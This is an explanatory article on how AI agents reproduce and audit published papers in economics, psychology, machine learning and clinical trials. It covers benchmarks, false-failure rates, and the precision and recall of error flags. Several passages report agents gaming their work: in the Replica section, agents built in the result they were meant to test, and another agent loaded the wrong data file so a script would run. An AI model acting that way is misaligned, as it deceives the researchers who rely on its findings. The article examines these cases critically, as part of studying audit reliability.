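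The low correlation with the human estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 82 studies, a correlation of 0.11 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.32, and a few extreme effect sizes can shift it considerably. Multi100's analysts could also pursue any analysis they thought defensible, whereas Holtdirk and colleagues told the agent to let the paper's methods section guide its choices. An agent that followed this instruction would tend to produce estimates closer to the published ones. Before drawing strong conclusions from the 0.11, one would also want to know how closely the human estimates correlated with the published ones.

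But if the agent was following the methods section, removing it should have made the agent's results worse. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the structure of the dataset mostly determine what the agent does. It finds one plausible way to connect them, and further detail has little influence. In that case the agent is running a single robustness check of its own rather than rebuilding the authors' analysis, and a different number would be weak evidence about whether the published one can be reproduced.

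However, the comparison may understate the value of a methods section. About half the sample produced few close matches even with the full paper, so the match rate there could not fall much. The tables, which were not removed, probably also listed many of the controls and sample sizes. And Kohler and colleagues, who scored whole tables rather than a single claim, traced the largest share of their discrepancies to papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly.

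Anchoring on the conclusion is harder to dismiss than anchoring on the number. Every run, including those with only the abstract, began with a claim that stated the direction of the effect, and the first option on the answer form was "same conclusion as original study". The agent agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of the 82 studies, and the human analysts did so in 83%. If the humans had good reasons for their doubts, the agent's extra agreement is a fault. The scoring can't show whether they did, because it measures agreement with the published claim. An analyst who endorsed every paper without reading it would score 100%.

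A more direct test would be to change the results printed in a paper but leave the data alone. An anchored agent's estimates would then shift toward the altered numbers.

### Claims that failed with new data

Always agreeing with the original paper is a poor strategy on a benchmark that includes findings that failed to replicate. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on 39 claims that human teams in SCORE had already tested on new data. For 20 of the claims, the new data met the criteria that the team had set in advance, such as a statistically significant effect in the original direction. An agent that answered "replicates" every time would therefore score 51%.

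GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims (77%). The older reasoning model o3 agreed on 67%, GPT-4o on 62% and GPT-5-mini on 49%, which is no better than guessing. With so few claims, the 95% interval for GPT-5 is wide, from about 62% to 87%. The human verdicts may also be wrong, because a single replication can miss a real effect. Still, GPT-5's score shows that it could often reject a published claim when the data went against it.

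GPT-5 achieved this with considerable help from the human replicators' code, which it translated into Python where necessary. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it only the data, its verdicts matched the human teams' less often.

The agents also received a prepared dataset whether or not they had found the data themselves, so the 77% doesn't measure the search for new data, the hardest part of a replication. Nguyen and colleagues tested that search separately, on the 19 studies whose replication data were available online. GPT-5 found at least one correct source for 63% of them and all the necessary sources for only 16%. Even these figures are generous, because a link to the US Census Bureau's main data site could earn credit for a particular population file.

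An automated grader's approval of an audit is a poor substitute for checking the conclusion. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave o3 about 95 out of 100 for interpreting its results, yet o3 reached the wrong verdict on a third of the claims. With GPT-5 as judge, the score fell to 72.

A translated script can run without errors and still be wrong, as happened when an agent translated an R script that loaded a file called data_clean_5pct.rds. The agent's Python version crashed because it hadn't loaded any data, so the agent added a line to load data_clean.rds, a different file that also existed. The script then ran and gave the wrong answer. Code from newer models crashes much less often. Nguyen and colleagues counted 193 runtime errors for GPT-4o and 38 for GPT-5 on the observational studies. But their count comes from crash messages and error logs, so it would miss a mistake like loading the wrong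 file.

### Rebuilding machine-learning experiments

In machine learning, an agent can often rerun the experiment as well as the analysis of stored data. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, helped establish this kind of test. According to a summary by Nguyen and colleagues, it covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference and divides the work into 8,316 items for a language model to grade. The models it originally tested, including o1 and Claude 3.5, are long out of date. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) used a Codex agent with a reusable set of instructions on twelve case studies. They published the agent's complete workspaces so others can check how it got its results.

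*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) presents Replica, the largest recent test. The researchers made 310 tasks by removing individual figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. An agent has an hour to produce the missing figure, using the rest of the paper, internet access and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor. It can shrink the experiment if necessary. A GPT-5.5 agent then grades how well the attempt supports the paper's claim, whether it implements the real experiment and whether it involved cheating, along with the figure's appearance and the use of computing time. All the agents did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contains less about these papers, and that newer experiments are harder to scale down.

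Falck and colleagues also trained a small model, Faraday, to direct GPT-5.5 as its coding tool. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of the tasks held back from training. But it was trained with the same kind of grader that scored it, so part of its lead could come from learning what that grader rewards. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, though the researchers had picked cases in which the grader strongly favored Faraday. The experts' rankings agreed only weakly with one another (a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the grader's agreed with theirs even less (0.19).

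The individual attempts are more informative for an auditor than these scores. One figure from Voyager, an AI agent that learns skills by exploring a game world, tests whether those skills help with new tasks. Claude's best attempt skipped the exploration and supplied a library that already contained skills for solving the target tasks. In another case, GPT-5.5 had to show that a trained network could produce a regular rhythm. It chose starting values and added training objectives that steered the network toward that rhythm, then picked a saved version that showed it. Either figure could have passed for a successful replication, and only someone who read the code would have known that the agent had built in the result it was supposed to test.

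## Telling a failed run from a failed finding

A careless agent can produce a meaningless match or mismatch. Most causes of a mismatch are unrelated to whether the finding is true, so an auditor has to rule them out before accusing anyone.

### Where a mismatch comes from

A broken software environment usually makes a script crash, which is easy to notice. It is worse when the agent works around the missing software. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, a 2026 benchmark, uses 16 *Psychological Science* articles that had passed the journal's own reproducibility check. The benchmark had to add an unplanned category of failure called engine substitution. The original program isn't available, so the agent writes a replacement, such as a bootstrap (which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data) in place of a ready-made macro. The statistical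 model is the same, but the implementation differs, so the number may differ too.

Kohler and colleagues describe a milder case. One paper reported an F-statistic, a measure of how strongly an instrument is related to the treatment, without naming the type. The original analysis had used the type built into a Stata command. Claude Code used the default type from a Python library and earned a D for the table, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode reconstructed the right one by hand and earned a B.

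Often the materials needed to reproduce a result are missing. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 papers at random from a leading machine-learning conference. Authors had released code for 87 of them, but only eight had code that the agent could locate for every result it traced. Failing to find the code for a table doesn't show whether the table is right.

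The agent has to guess when a choice is undocumented. In another of the papers that Kohler and colleagues tested, Claude Code guessed the wrong survey codes for Democratic support, so its code ran without errors but measured the wrong group of people.

Other mistakes are the agent's alone, such as loading the wrong dataset from several with similar names. But when Kohler and colleagues looked informally at the largest gaps, most came from differences in units. For instance, the original paper reported dollars, and the data were in cents. An auditor who finds a coefficient off by a factor of exactly 100 should suspect units first.

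Comparing the agent's values with the printed ones can also create failures. In the *Psychological Science* benchmark, GPT-5.5 with the authors' code reproduced 73.3% of targets (groups of values that a paper reports together) when values that rounded to the printed figure also counted as correct. Under a strict tolerance, the same output scored 57.4%. For about 55% of the values, the strict tolerance was tighter than the precision of the printed number. If a paper prints 0.03 and the agent gets 0.0312, the values differ by 4% even though 0.0312 rounds to 0.03. The agent may also misread its target. When Kohler and colleagues checked 24 of their transcribed tables by hand, they found occasional small errors in the second or third decimal place, all in tables printed sideways or across several pages.

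Sometimes the original authors did make a mistake. It may be only a misprint, like the extra significance star in the immigration study that Alizadeh and colleagues examined, or it may be an error in the code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports a case in which padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length, had distorted an evaluation. In another, the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) in the code differed from the one in the paper's theory. Either of these code errors could change which conclusions are justified.

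The last cause is a result that depends on one specification. The original code reproduces it, but almost no other reasonable analysis does. Alizadeh and colleagues had Codex test from scratch, in 20 separate runs, whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With each run weighted equally, 23.4% of the models gave a significant negative effect, 15.8% gave a significant positive one, and 60.8% had confidence intervals that included zero. A researcher who had published a single significant estimate in either direction could share error-free code and still see most re-implementations fail. These failures are informative because they show how much the finding depends on one choice. But an auditor can recognize the pattern only after running many specifications, since a single failed rebuild looks the same as one caused by a wrong guess about survey codes.

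### Seventy-two coefficients, with and without the code

The same immigration question provides the clearest demonstration of how documentation affects a verdict. Brady and Finnigan's original 2014 study mostly found no effect, and two of its tables contain 72 country-level coefficients. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 to reproduce those coefficients at five levels of information, from the research question and data alone to the full methods and code.

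The strict test required the agent to match the odds ratio (how much the odds of supporting a policy multiply when the predictor rises by one unit), the z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the number of significance stars, with the figures rounded to three decimals as in the paper. The looser test required only the right sign and the right conclusion about whether the result was statistically significant.

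| What had to match, and what the agent had | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts, from the methods alone | under 1% | 1.1% |
| All three parts, with the model specification and results | under 1% | 39.4% |
| Odds ratio only, with the specification | 17.2% | 58.1% |
| Sign and significance, from the methods alone | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| Sign and significance, with the specification | over 91% | over 91% |
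| All three parts, with the original code | 100% | 100% |

In one study, running the code reproduces all 72 coefficients, but an auditor who had the paper but not the code, and who required exact numbers, would have marked nearly all of them as failures. Requiring only that the sign and significance match would greatly reduce these false failures, but agents working from the methods alone still got one or the other wrong for 22% to 31% of the coefficients.

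The 39.4% for Codex is an average of five runs at that level. Two matched at least 95.8% of the coefficients, and the other three came out near zero. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the successful runs happened to reproduce the original study's Stata routine and rounding, while the others used sensible Python code that did something slightly different. With the same model, files and instructions, one auditor could therefore have reported an almost perfect reproduction and another a complete failure.

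Most of the persistent misses that Alizadeh and colleagues inspected came from four undocumented choices in the original study: how it treated the missing-income code 999,996, how it filled in self-employment values for people outside the labor force, how it sorted education codes that differ between the 1996 and 2006 survey waves into three categories, and which country it left out as the baseline for the country indicators. The choice of baseline shouldn't change the other coefficients in a standard model, since it only changes which country the others are compared with, so the first three choices probably caused most of these misses. The original study's archived Stata file shows how all four choices were made.

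Alizadeh and colleagues report a 100% match for the runs with full access, but they also note that one significance marker disagreed in every run. The paper being reproduced printed two stars on a z-score of 2.458, which the table's legend would give only one, and no code could fix that misprint. Among the misses they describe, it is the only confirmed error in the paper being reproduced, and it doesn't change the conclusion.

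### Assigning each discrepancy to a source

Kohler and colleagues tried to automate this kind of diagnosis. For every result graded B or lower, GPT-5.4 in Codex found the relevant lines in the original code and in the agent's script and described the difference that caused the gap. An automated check then compared the paper, the extracted summary of its methods and the two pieces of code to find where they diverged.

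It traced more than three quarters of the divergences to a specific source. Incomplete or inaccurate papers caused the largest share. Agent errors came second, though they made up a fairly minor share for the strongest agents. Missing data caused another substantial share, and some divergences arose because the summary had left out a detail before the agent began work.

The largest category, "original error", has a label that is easy to misread. It contains faults in the papers' descriptions, since all 48 papers reproduce with their own code, and Kohler and colleagues warn that it doesn't imply the findings are wrong. The count also depends on the agent. If the text omits a code and the agent guesses it correctly, there is no discrepancy to attribute, so an agent that guesses better makes the same paper look better documented.

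The attributions are also less reliable than the flagged divergences. Human reviewers agreed that 49 of 53 flagged divergences were meaningful (92%), but they confirmed the assigned source for only 33 of those 49 (67%). They were unsure about ten and rejected six. When Kohler and colleagues had Claude assign the sources instead, the share attributed to the agent changed. The main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models under review, which is awkward when the question is whether the agent or the author made the mistake. An auditor could reasonably trust such a system to find where two analyses diverge, then have a person decide which one is at fault.

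For the *Psychological Science* benchmark, a model drafts each diagnosis, and two human reviewers judge it independently. The share of each failure type will not be reported until the reviewers finish and agree well enough. Failures are sorted by the step at which the analysis went wrong: cleaning the data, defining variables, specifying the model or computing the result. Engine substitution has its own category, and missing materials and unusable output are kept apart from all of these. In the immigration study, mishandling the missing-income code would be a cleaning error, and misreading the education categories would be an error in defining a variable. Knowing the step is often more useful than knowing who or what was at fault, because it shows the auditor what to rerun.

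Both systems rely on comparing the agent's code with the authors' code. When the authors haven't released any, neither system can tell whether a reproduction failed because the agent guessed wrong or because the finding is wrong.

### Two audits of one conference

In July 2026, two projects used AI agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The results sounded terrible, and they are a good test of how well missing materials can be distinguished from wrong claims.

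The first came from SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist. It audited all 168 papers the conference selected for talks, out of 23,918 submissions. SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper claim by claim. Only 104 of the papers had released code, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the audit. SAI completed 105 reproductions. Of these, 34 recovered more than 40% of the paper's claims, including eight that recovered more than 80%.

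Another news account, by 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the 34 and the eight as counts out of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims, and describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce. That description is too strong, because those 58 are the papers for which the agent recovered 40% of the claims or fewer, so a paper with two of its five claims confirmed would be among them. But 程 adds that failing to reproduce is very different from fraud, and lists missing files and broken software libraries among the causes.

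The scores give a rough idea of how much these obstacles matter. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. That rises to 42% for papers with at least three checkable claims, and to as much as 50% with a different minimum, if we leave out experiments that never started, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Unfinished runs explain a good part of the low scores, but in a typical paper at least half of the claims still didn't reproduce when the experiments ran.

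That remainder is hard to interpret because it could come from false claims, vague instructions or mistakes by the agent. Kohler and colleagues chose papers that people had already reproduced, but SAI took every paper selected for a talk, and few people could afford to rerun them. SAI estimates that the median cost of rerunning a paper in full would be about $8,900 at public cloud prices, according to 机器之心. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and reach nearly $2.2 million for one.

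A few cases are clear. Four papers depend on models that are no longer online, so nobody can rerun those experiments, and the failure is not evidence against the results. At the other extreme, one paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trains only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but its authors released a model with 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Either the claim is wrong or they uploaded a different version from the one they described, and they should be able to establish which. A third paper has a table of reliability scores assigned by a judge model, but the released code includes neither that model nor a script to compute the scores. The table is therefore unsupported, though it could still be accurate.

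The second project was a public contest run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, states the aim of reproducing the major claims of every paper at the conference. Abid reports that over 19 days, 1,221 participants and their coding agents published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The project had extracted 35,908 claims from those papers.

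At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the inconclusive cases came from missing materials or tests that were too small in scale.

The 23% is less damning than it sounds, because it counts every paper with at least one claim marked false, and papers had about 16 claims on average. If all the claims were true, and agents tested each one once and wrongly falsified 1.6% of them at random, about 23% of papers would still have at least one claim marked false. The real process was more complicated, and some of the errors were certainly genuine, since authors whom the organizers contacted confirmed several and began corrections.

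Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers. If all of those are among the 23% with a falsified or contested claim, teams disagreed on nearly half of that group. Abid notes that reviewers later disproved some of the supposed falsifications.

The scoring rules may have encouraged confident verdicts. Hugging Face awarded two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a reproduction at toy scale and none for anything else. A participant who reported that a dataset was missing therefore earned nothing for that claim. Participants could also replace a commercial model with an open one of a similar class and still receive full credit. This is a sensible way to save money, but the replacement may also be the reason a result fails. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, an automated judge issued all the verdicts and the organizers froze them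 at the deadline, so a falsification stays on the board even if someone later disproves it.

An ordinary rerun could easily have missed some of the confirmed errors. In one case, the counterexamples appeared only after a long time, and the original experiments were too short to reveal them. An agent that faithfully repeated those experiments would have counted the claim as reproduced.

### How likely a reported failure is to be real

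Bayes' rule combines these considerations into one number. Let π be the share of papers that truly fail to reproduce, and let f be the share of sound papers that the agent wrongly fails. If the agent catches every true failure, the chance that a reported failure is real is

π / (π + (1 − π) × f).

Suppose π is 9%, the share of *Psychological Science* articles that human teams could not reproduce from the final data, and f is 22%, the share of papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench on which Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got at least one answer wrong. Out of 1,000 papers, 90 truly fail and 910 are sound. The agent reports all 90 true failures and wrongly fails about 200 sound papers, so 90 of its 290 reported failures, or 31%, are real. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got at least one answer wrong on 64% of papers in the same benchmark. At that rate, the agent wrongly fails about 582 sound papers, and only 13%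 of its reported failures are real.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular audit. The two inputs come from different papers, and the benchmark's agents worked without seeing the published results, whereas an auditor who notices a mismatch can go back and look for a mistake. Newer models probably make fewer errors. But no agent catches every true failure, and if an agent caught 70% of them, the 31% would fall to 24%.

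By the same formula, if 9% of papers truly fail, an agent must wrongly fail fewer than about 10% of sound papers for a reported failure to be more likely real than false. That is much harder without the authors' code. In the *Psychological Science* benchmark, both agents missed about 60% of targets when they didn't have the code, although every article had passed a human check.

"Real" here means only that a competent person with the same files would also fail to get the published numbers. That could happen because the authors deposited the wrong version of a file, so the finding could still be true.

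### What a second run adds

If the agent's mistakes were independent across runs, repeating a failed run would be very informative. At a 22% error rate, a sound paper would fail twice in a row only 4.8% of the time. The probability that the failures reflected a real problem would rise to 67% after two failures and 90% after three.

The mistakes are rarely independent, because whatever misled the agent the first time is usually still there. The table shows the effect of correlation between runs in failures on sound papers, again assuming that 9% of papers truly fail and the agent catches all of them. At the lower error rate, a correlation of 0.5 raises a sound paper's chance of failing twice from 4.8% to 13.4%.

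| Evidence that the paper fails | If the agent wrongly fails 22% of sound papers | If it wrongly fails 64% |
|---|---|---|
| One failed run | 31% | 13% |
| Two failed runs, independent mistakes | 67% | 19% |
| Two failed runs, mistakes correlated at 0.5 | 42% | 16% |
| Two failed runs, the same mistakes both times | 31% | 13% |

The immigration study produced both extremes. When Codex had the specification and results, three of its five runs came out near zero. If each new run had the same 60% chance of failing, five in a row would fail only about 8% of the time, so rerunning it would soon have shown that the numbers were recoverable. Claude Code averaged under 1% at every level without the code, so rerunning it would have produced more failures without adding information.

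Switching to another model helps only if the new one doesn't have the same problem. In Kohler and colleagues' pipeline, every agent receives the same extracted summary of the paper. If the summary omits an exclusion, seven combinations of model and harness can all make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like strong evidence. Pairs of agents gave a paper the same grade 33% to 55% of the time, and grades no more than one step apart 68% to 87% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from papers that both agents got right. But since all the papers reproduce with their original code, when two agents both gave a paper a bad grade, either both made mistakes or both lacked something they needed.

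Two runs on the same paper may test different things. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve runs on four papers, in which the agent first turned each paper's claims into a list of targets. The agent finished every run and reported that it had matched all its targets, but both the targets and how accurately it matched the paper's numbers varied between runs on the same paper.

A useful second run therefore changes whatever could have caused the first failure. It might start from a fresh reading of the paper, use the authors' statistics program, or try the other plausible meaning of an ambiguous code. The agent shouldn't see the published number during this run. If a blind run matches the published value to three decimals, that success outweighs several earlier failures, because a wrong analysis would seldom produce the same digits by chance. If the authors' analysis code is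 available, running it is a better use of money than a tenth re-implementation. If it isn't, emailing the authors costs even less.

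## Finding errors in published papers

An auditor can look for errors whether or not the code reproduces the published numbers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of submitted code, after which the authors could be asked for a clarification or repair. In the first round, such a request seemed justified for 17 of the 85 checks that failed and three of the 48 that succeeded, so a failed check was about three times as likely to justify one.

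Agents have also begun to search older work for errors. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reports that they are good at finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which uses language models to look for mistakes in published AI papers, argues for correcting old work because later studies build on it and can spread its errors.

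### How an agent searches

Much of the search consists of comparing the paper's text with its code. The agent lists what the paper says about its methods, finds the code for each step, and checks whether the two agree. *Dude* (2026) presents a system that also works from the code to the paper, which can reveal steps missing from the text. One agent reads the claims already taken from the paper and extracts only new ones from the code. Another agent discards the trivial ones and compares the rest with the text.

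Whether a step is trivial depends on the paper. *Dude* gives the example of code that stores a model's numbers in a compact 8-bit format. A paper about compressing models has to report this step because it directly affects the claimed memory savings, but the same code hardly matters in a paper about a new design for classifying data.

Tools also differ in what they count as an error. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for comparing papers with their code, counts a mismatch only if the code does something different from what the paper describes. It excludes missing code, differences in adjustable settings such as the learning rate, and bugs unrelated to the paper's description. An auditor using this definition would ignore a bug that ruined the results but contradicted nothing in the paper. Another auditor might report every missing file and produce a much longer list for the same paper.

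An agent can sometimes check a paper's numbers using only what is printed in it. Suppose a table gives a coefficient of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.12. Their ratio is 1.5, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13 in an ordinary two-sided test, so a printed p-value of 0.03 would be wrong. Similarly, if 25 people give whole-number ratings, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so 3.47 is impossible. With the data, an agent can recompute whole tables.

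An agent can check a suspected bug by writing a small test with a known answer. In one of the errors confirmed at ICML, filler tokens distorted an evaluation. An agent could test for this by evaluating the same text twice, adding extra filler the second time. If the score changes, the code has a bug, and anyone can rerun the test to confirm it.

AuditOwl, the system Iversen and colleagues built to audit NeurIPS papers, has a second agent try to refute each flag as a final step, to reduce false flags. About half of its findings also come with a test that a person can run.

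An agent asked to refute an auditor's findings needs information the auditor lacked. In a *Code Audit Report* from Agents4Science, a Stanford conference for research done largely by AI, the auditor flagged the model names "gpt-5", "o3" and "o4-mini" in a submission's code as a critical problem, saying that no such models existed "as of January 2025". All three were released later. A second agent with equally old training data would probably have upheld the flag, whereas one that looked up the names online would have dropped it. The auditor also noted that the submission contained no experimental outputs, which anyone can check by opening the folder.

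### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the real errors that a tool finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. If a tool finds T real errors, misses M and raises F false flags, then

recall = T / (T + M), and precision = T / (T + F).

Missed errors affect only recall, and false flags affect only precision, so a tool can do very well on one and badly on the other. If a set of papers contains 100 real errors, a tool that flags 10 of them and nothing else has 100% precision but only 10% recall.

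| | Flags raised | Real errors found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious tool | 10 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| Eager tool | 2,000 | 100 | 100% | 5% |

An author checking a draft might prefer a tool that flags more possible errors, even if more of the flags are false, because dismissing a false flag takes only a few minutes. But someone who plans to publish accusations about other people's papers needs a tool that rarely raises false flags.

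Precision, the share of flags that identify real errors, also depends on how common errors are. A benchmark in which every paper has an error therefore can't show how often flags will be correct in a literature with fewer errors.

Researchers can estimate precision by having people check a sample of a tool's flags. Recall is harder to measure, because researchers would need to know every error in a paper, including the ones nobody has noticed. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) points out that large collections of real papers with mistakes acknowledged by their authors are scarce. Researchers therefore plant errors in papers and count how many the tool finds.

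### Planted errors in economics

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built a benchmark called CRED for papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. It is named after its codebook, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects, which defines which errors count. They needed the benchmark because their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, and having skilled people review them all would have cost too much.

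They illustrate the task with an imaginary paper. It claims to use US Census Bureau data and a regression that allows for fixed differences between places and between years, and it reports an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A verifier (their term for an automated error checker) should establish three things, each of which has a definite answer: whether the data came from the Census Bureau, whether the code runs that regression, and whether it gives those numbers.

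In the main test, each paper contains one known error, and a verifier's recall is the share of those errors it detects. The first reasoning models found around 30% about eighteen months before the September 2026 report. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 configurations, so the highest score probably benefited from a little luck, but luck can't account for the rise from 30%.

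Real papers often contain more than one error. If a verifier with 99% recall caught each error independently, it would find every error in a five-error paper about 95% of the time. At the February level of recall, it would do so about 40% of the time. The true figures are probably lower, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found, in a test of 18 of the 80 configurations, that recall falls when a paper contains several errors.

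The 99% also has no matching figure for precision. To evaluate precision, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge findings from the older Codex 5.5 at its high setting, which had the best recall when they chose it. Codex 5.6 Sol might find more errors because it understands the papers better, or partly because it flags more things. Its recall score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the model's confidence scores too poorly calibrated to decide which flags can skip human review, so a person has to check even the high-confidence ones. If the scores were well calibrated, 95% of the flags given 95% confidence would be right, and a user could accept those automatically and send only the rest to a person.

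Combining cheap models can raise recall. The lowest cost of finding a fifth of the errors fell more than 400-fold in eight months, and groups made up mostly of open-weight models were very cost-effective. If three models each caught half the errors independently, together they would catch 87.5%. Their false flags would also add up, unless another step removed them.

A more basic limitation of planted errors is that they test only for the kinds of error in a benchmark's codebook, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that theirs is complete. Planted errors are also known to be errors, whereas the most important flag in a contested paper may concern a choice that many researchers in the field defend, such as how to cluster standard errors. No answer key can settle whether that choice is wrong. A high score is also little evidence that an agent can find problems that leave no trace in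 the text, code or data, such as responses that interviewers carefully invented.

Planted errors can't measure precision well either. When a tool flags something other than the planted error, the flag may be false, or the tool may have found a mistake that was already in the paper. A person has to check each of these flags to find out which.

### Planted errors in clinical trials

In autumn 2026, news outlets reported that AI models were far better than people at finding errors in medical papers, based on a preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The preprint builds on a 2008 experiment in which 607 peer reviewers read three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained planted errors. One error was a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments.

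The human reviewers caught about 27% of the errors. The 15 language models that Rust's team tested caught between 53% and 96%, according to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a Polish news report from November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score. Гоменюк's *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (2026) gives 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna. The models' average times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

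The old manuscripts had been discussed in the literature for years, so a model could have learned about their errors in training. To reduce this risk, Rust's team added randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 scored 99% on the newer papers, slightly better than on the old ones, so memorization is unlikely to explain its score.

Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written each one. Both graders come from Anthropic, as does the top-scoring model, Opus 5.5. The answer key limits favoritism, but Opus 5.5 led GPT-6.1 Sol by only two percentage points, and a different judge might have reversed that order.

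The comparison with people is uneven because the 2008 reviewers were doing ordinary peer review, in which a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Their 27% may understate what they could have found if asked for every error. Still, reviewers do miss many errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which each manuscript had nine significant errors. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. The gap between 27% and 96% is too large for the difference in tasks to explain easily.

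These percentages all measure recall, so a model that found every planted error would get the same score whether it invented no other errors or 20. An editor would have to sort the invented errors from the real ones. Гоменюк adds that an error in an article doesn't prove that the study itself was flawed. If a paper fails to explain how patients were assigned to treatments, the researchers may still have assigned them properly. An agent that reads only the manuscript can't tell whether they did, and for most trials it can't check the patient data because access is restricted.

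Broader comparisons of AI and human reviews don't measure precision directly. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also describe two earlier studies at medical journals with opposite results. At BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. A review can be detailed, clear and useful to an editor while containing a false accusation, so an auditor shouldn't treat good ratings as evidence that individual flags are right.

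### When people check the flags

The NeurIPS audit by Iversen and colleagues measured how often reported discrepancies were incorrect or trivial, which CRED's headline figure leaves out. AuditOwl raised 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of the discrepancies as high or medium severity. Eleven machine-learning researchers then evaluated 120 findings from 30 of the papers. They judged two findings incorrect (1.7%) and another ten trivial, for a combined 10.0%.

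If those 120 findings are typical, about ten of the 609 are wrong and another 50 or so are trivial. The sample contained only two wrong findings, so the error rate is quite uncertain. A simple 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 6%, and the true uncertainty is greater because several findings came from each paper. Even at 6%, most of the findings would be correct.

This precision probably doesn't hold for every kind of flag. Most of AuditOwl's flags concern incomplete code or differences between the paper and the code. A researcher can confirm these by looking for the missing script or reading two short passages side by side. It is much harder to confirm that a study used the wrong control group or that its conclusion doesn't follow. AuditOwl also flagged bugs and serious methodological problems, but the 1.7% doesn't show how often it was right about those.

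It also doesn't show how many errors AuditOwl missed. The second agent was meant to maximize precision, and a strict refuter will sometimes reject a real error because the evidence is incomplete. Someone could measure this by planting errors in the same repositories and counting how many AuditOwl still reported after the second pass. Researchers with an AI tool also won't necessarily find more errors than researchers without one, since in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) the assisted teams had no overall advantage in assessing reproducibility.

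### How many errors affect a conclusion?

The largest search so far covers economics. Schwartz and colleagues examined 4,452 articles dating back to 2000 and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%), counting discrepancies in appendices.

Like the ICML count of papers with at least one falsified claim, this total includes an article even if only one number is off, whether through a rounding error in an appendix table or a mistake in the estimate that gives the article its title.

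Some of the discrepancies may also come from errors in the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues describe reproduction partly as a check on whether the workflow has interpreted the original code and methods correctly, so a number that differs from the published one may reflect a misinterpretation. The counts are provisional because they are still improving the workflow, and the calculations for appendices are less complete than those for the articles.

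Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, although Anthropic hasn't endorsed the results. AI companies benefit from evidence that language models can find what economists missed, so it would be valuable for people with no stake in the result to check a random sample of the flags. Schwartz and colleagues describe the workflow as open-source and plan to release it, which would make this easier.

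The workflow isn't designed to evaluate articles, so it doesn't establish how many main conclusions would change. Schwartz and colleagues had a language model evaluate a sample of the articles, focusing on whether the conclusions were stable, but that evaluation would also need checking.

Human audits suggest the share is much smaller than 78%. The teams that checked *Psychological Science* found potentially consequential problems in roughly a quarter of all the articles. Probably fewer than that had conclusions that would be overturned, because an error that could affect an estimate often changes it only slightly. The figure is also only a rough guide for economics, where articles use different data and methods.

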